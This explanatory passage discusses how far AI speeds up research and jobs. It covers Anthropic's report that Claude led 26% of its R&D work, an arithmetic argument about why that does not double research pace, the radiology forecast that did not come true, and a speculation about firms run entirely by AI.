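Anthropic has looked for a similar effect on its own research. In September 2026 it reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. But the company found no sustained doubling of its research pace that it could attribute to AI. The 26% is uncertain because Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led.

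Even if the 26% figure is right, we shouldn't expect research to go twice as fast. An AI that did 26% of the work instantly and gave no help with the rest would make the whole about 1.35 times faster. To double the speed, AI would have to remove at least half of the time that research takes. Research could still have become 1.3 or even 1.8 times faster without doubling in speed.

Radiology shows how a job can survive even when AI does the job's best-known task well. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years. Narayanan notes that forecasters still expect the profession to grow for decades. He suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks, and he doesn't think the forecasts depend on anyone having identified a skill at which radiologists beat AI.

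All of this evidence comes from AI that works inside human organisations, where people still set priorities, review results and answer for mistakes, all at human speed. A firm made up entirely of AI systems could remove many of those delays, so it might turn faster coding into far more releases than the firms in these studies did. It would still need computing power for its experiments and have to find users, whether people or other AI systems.
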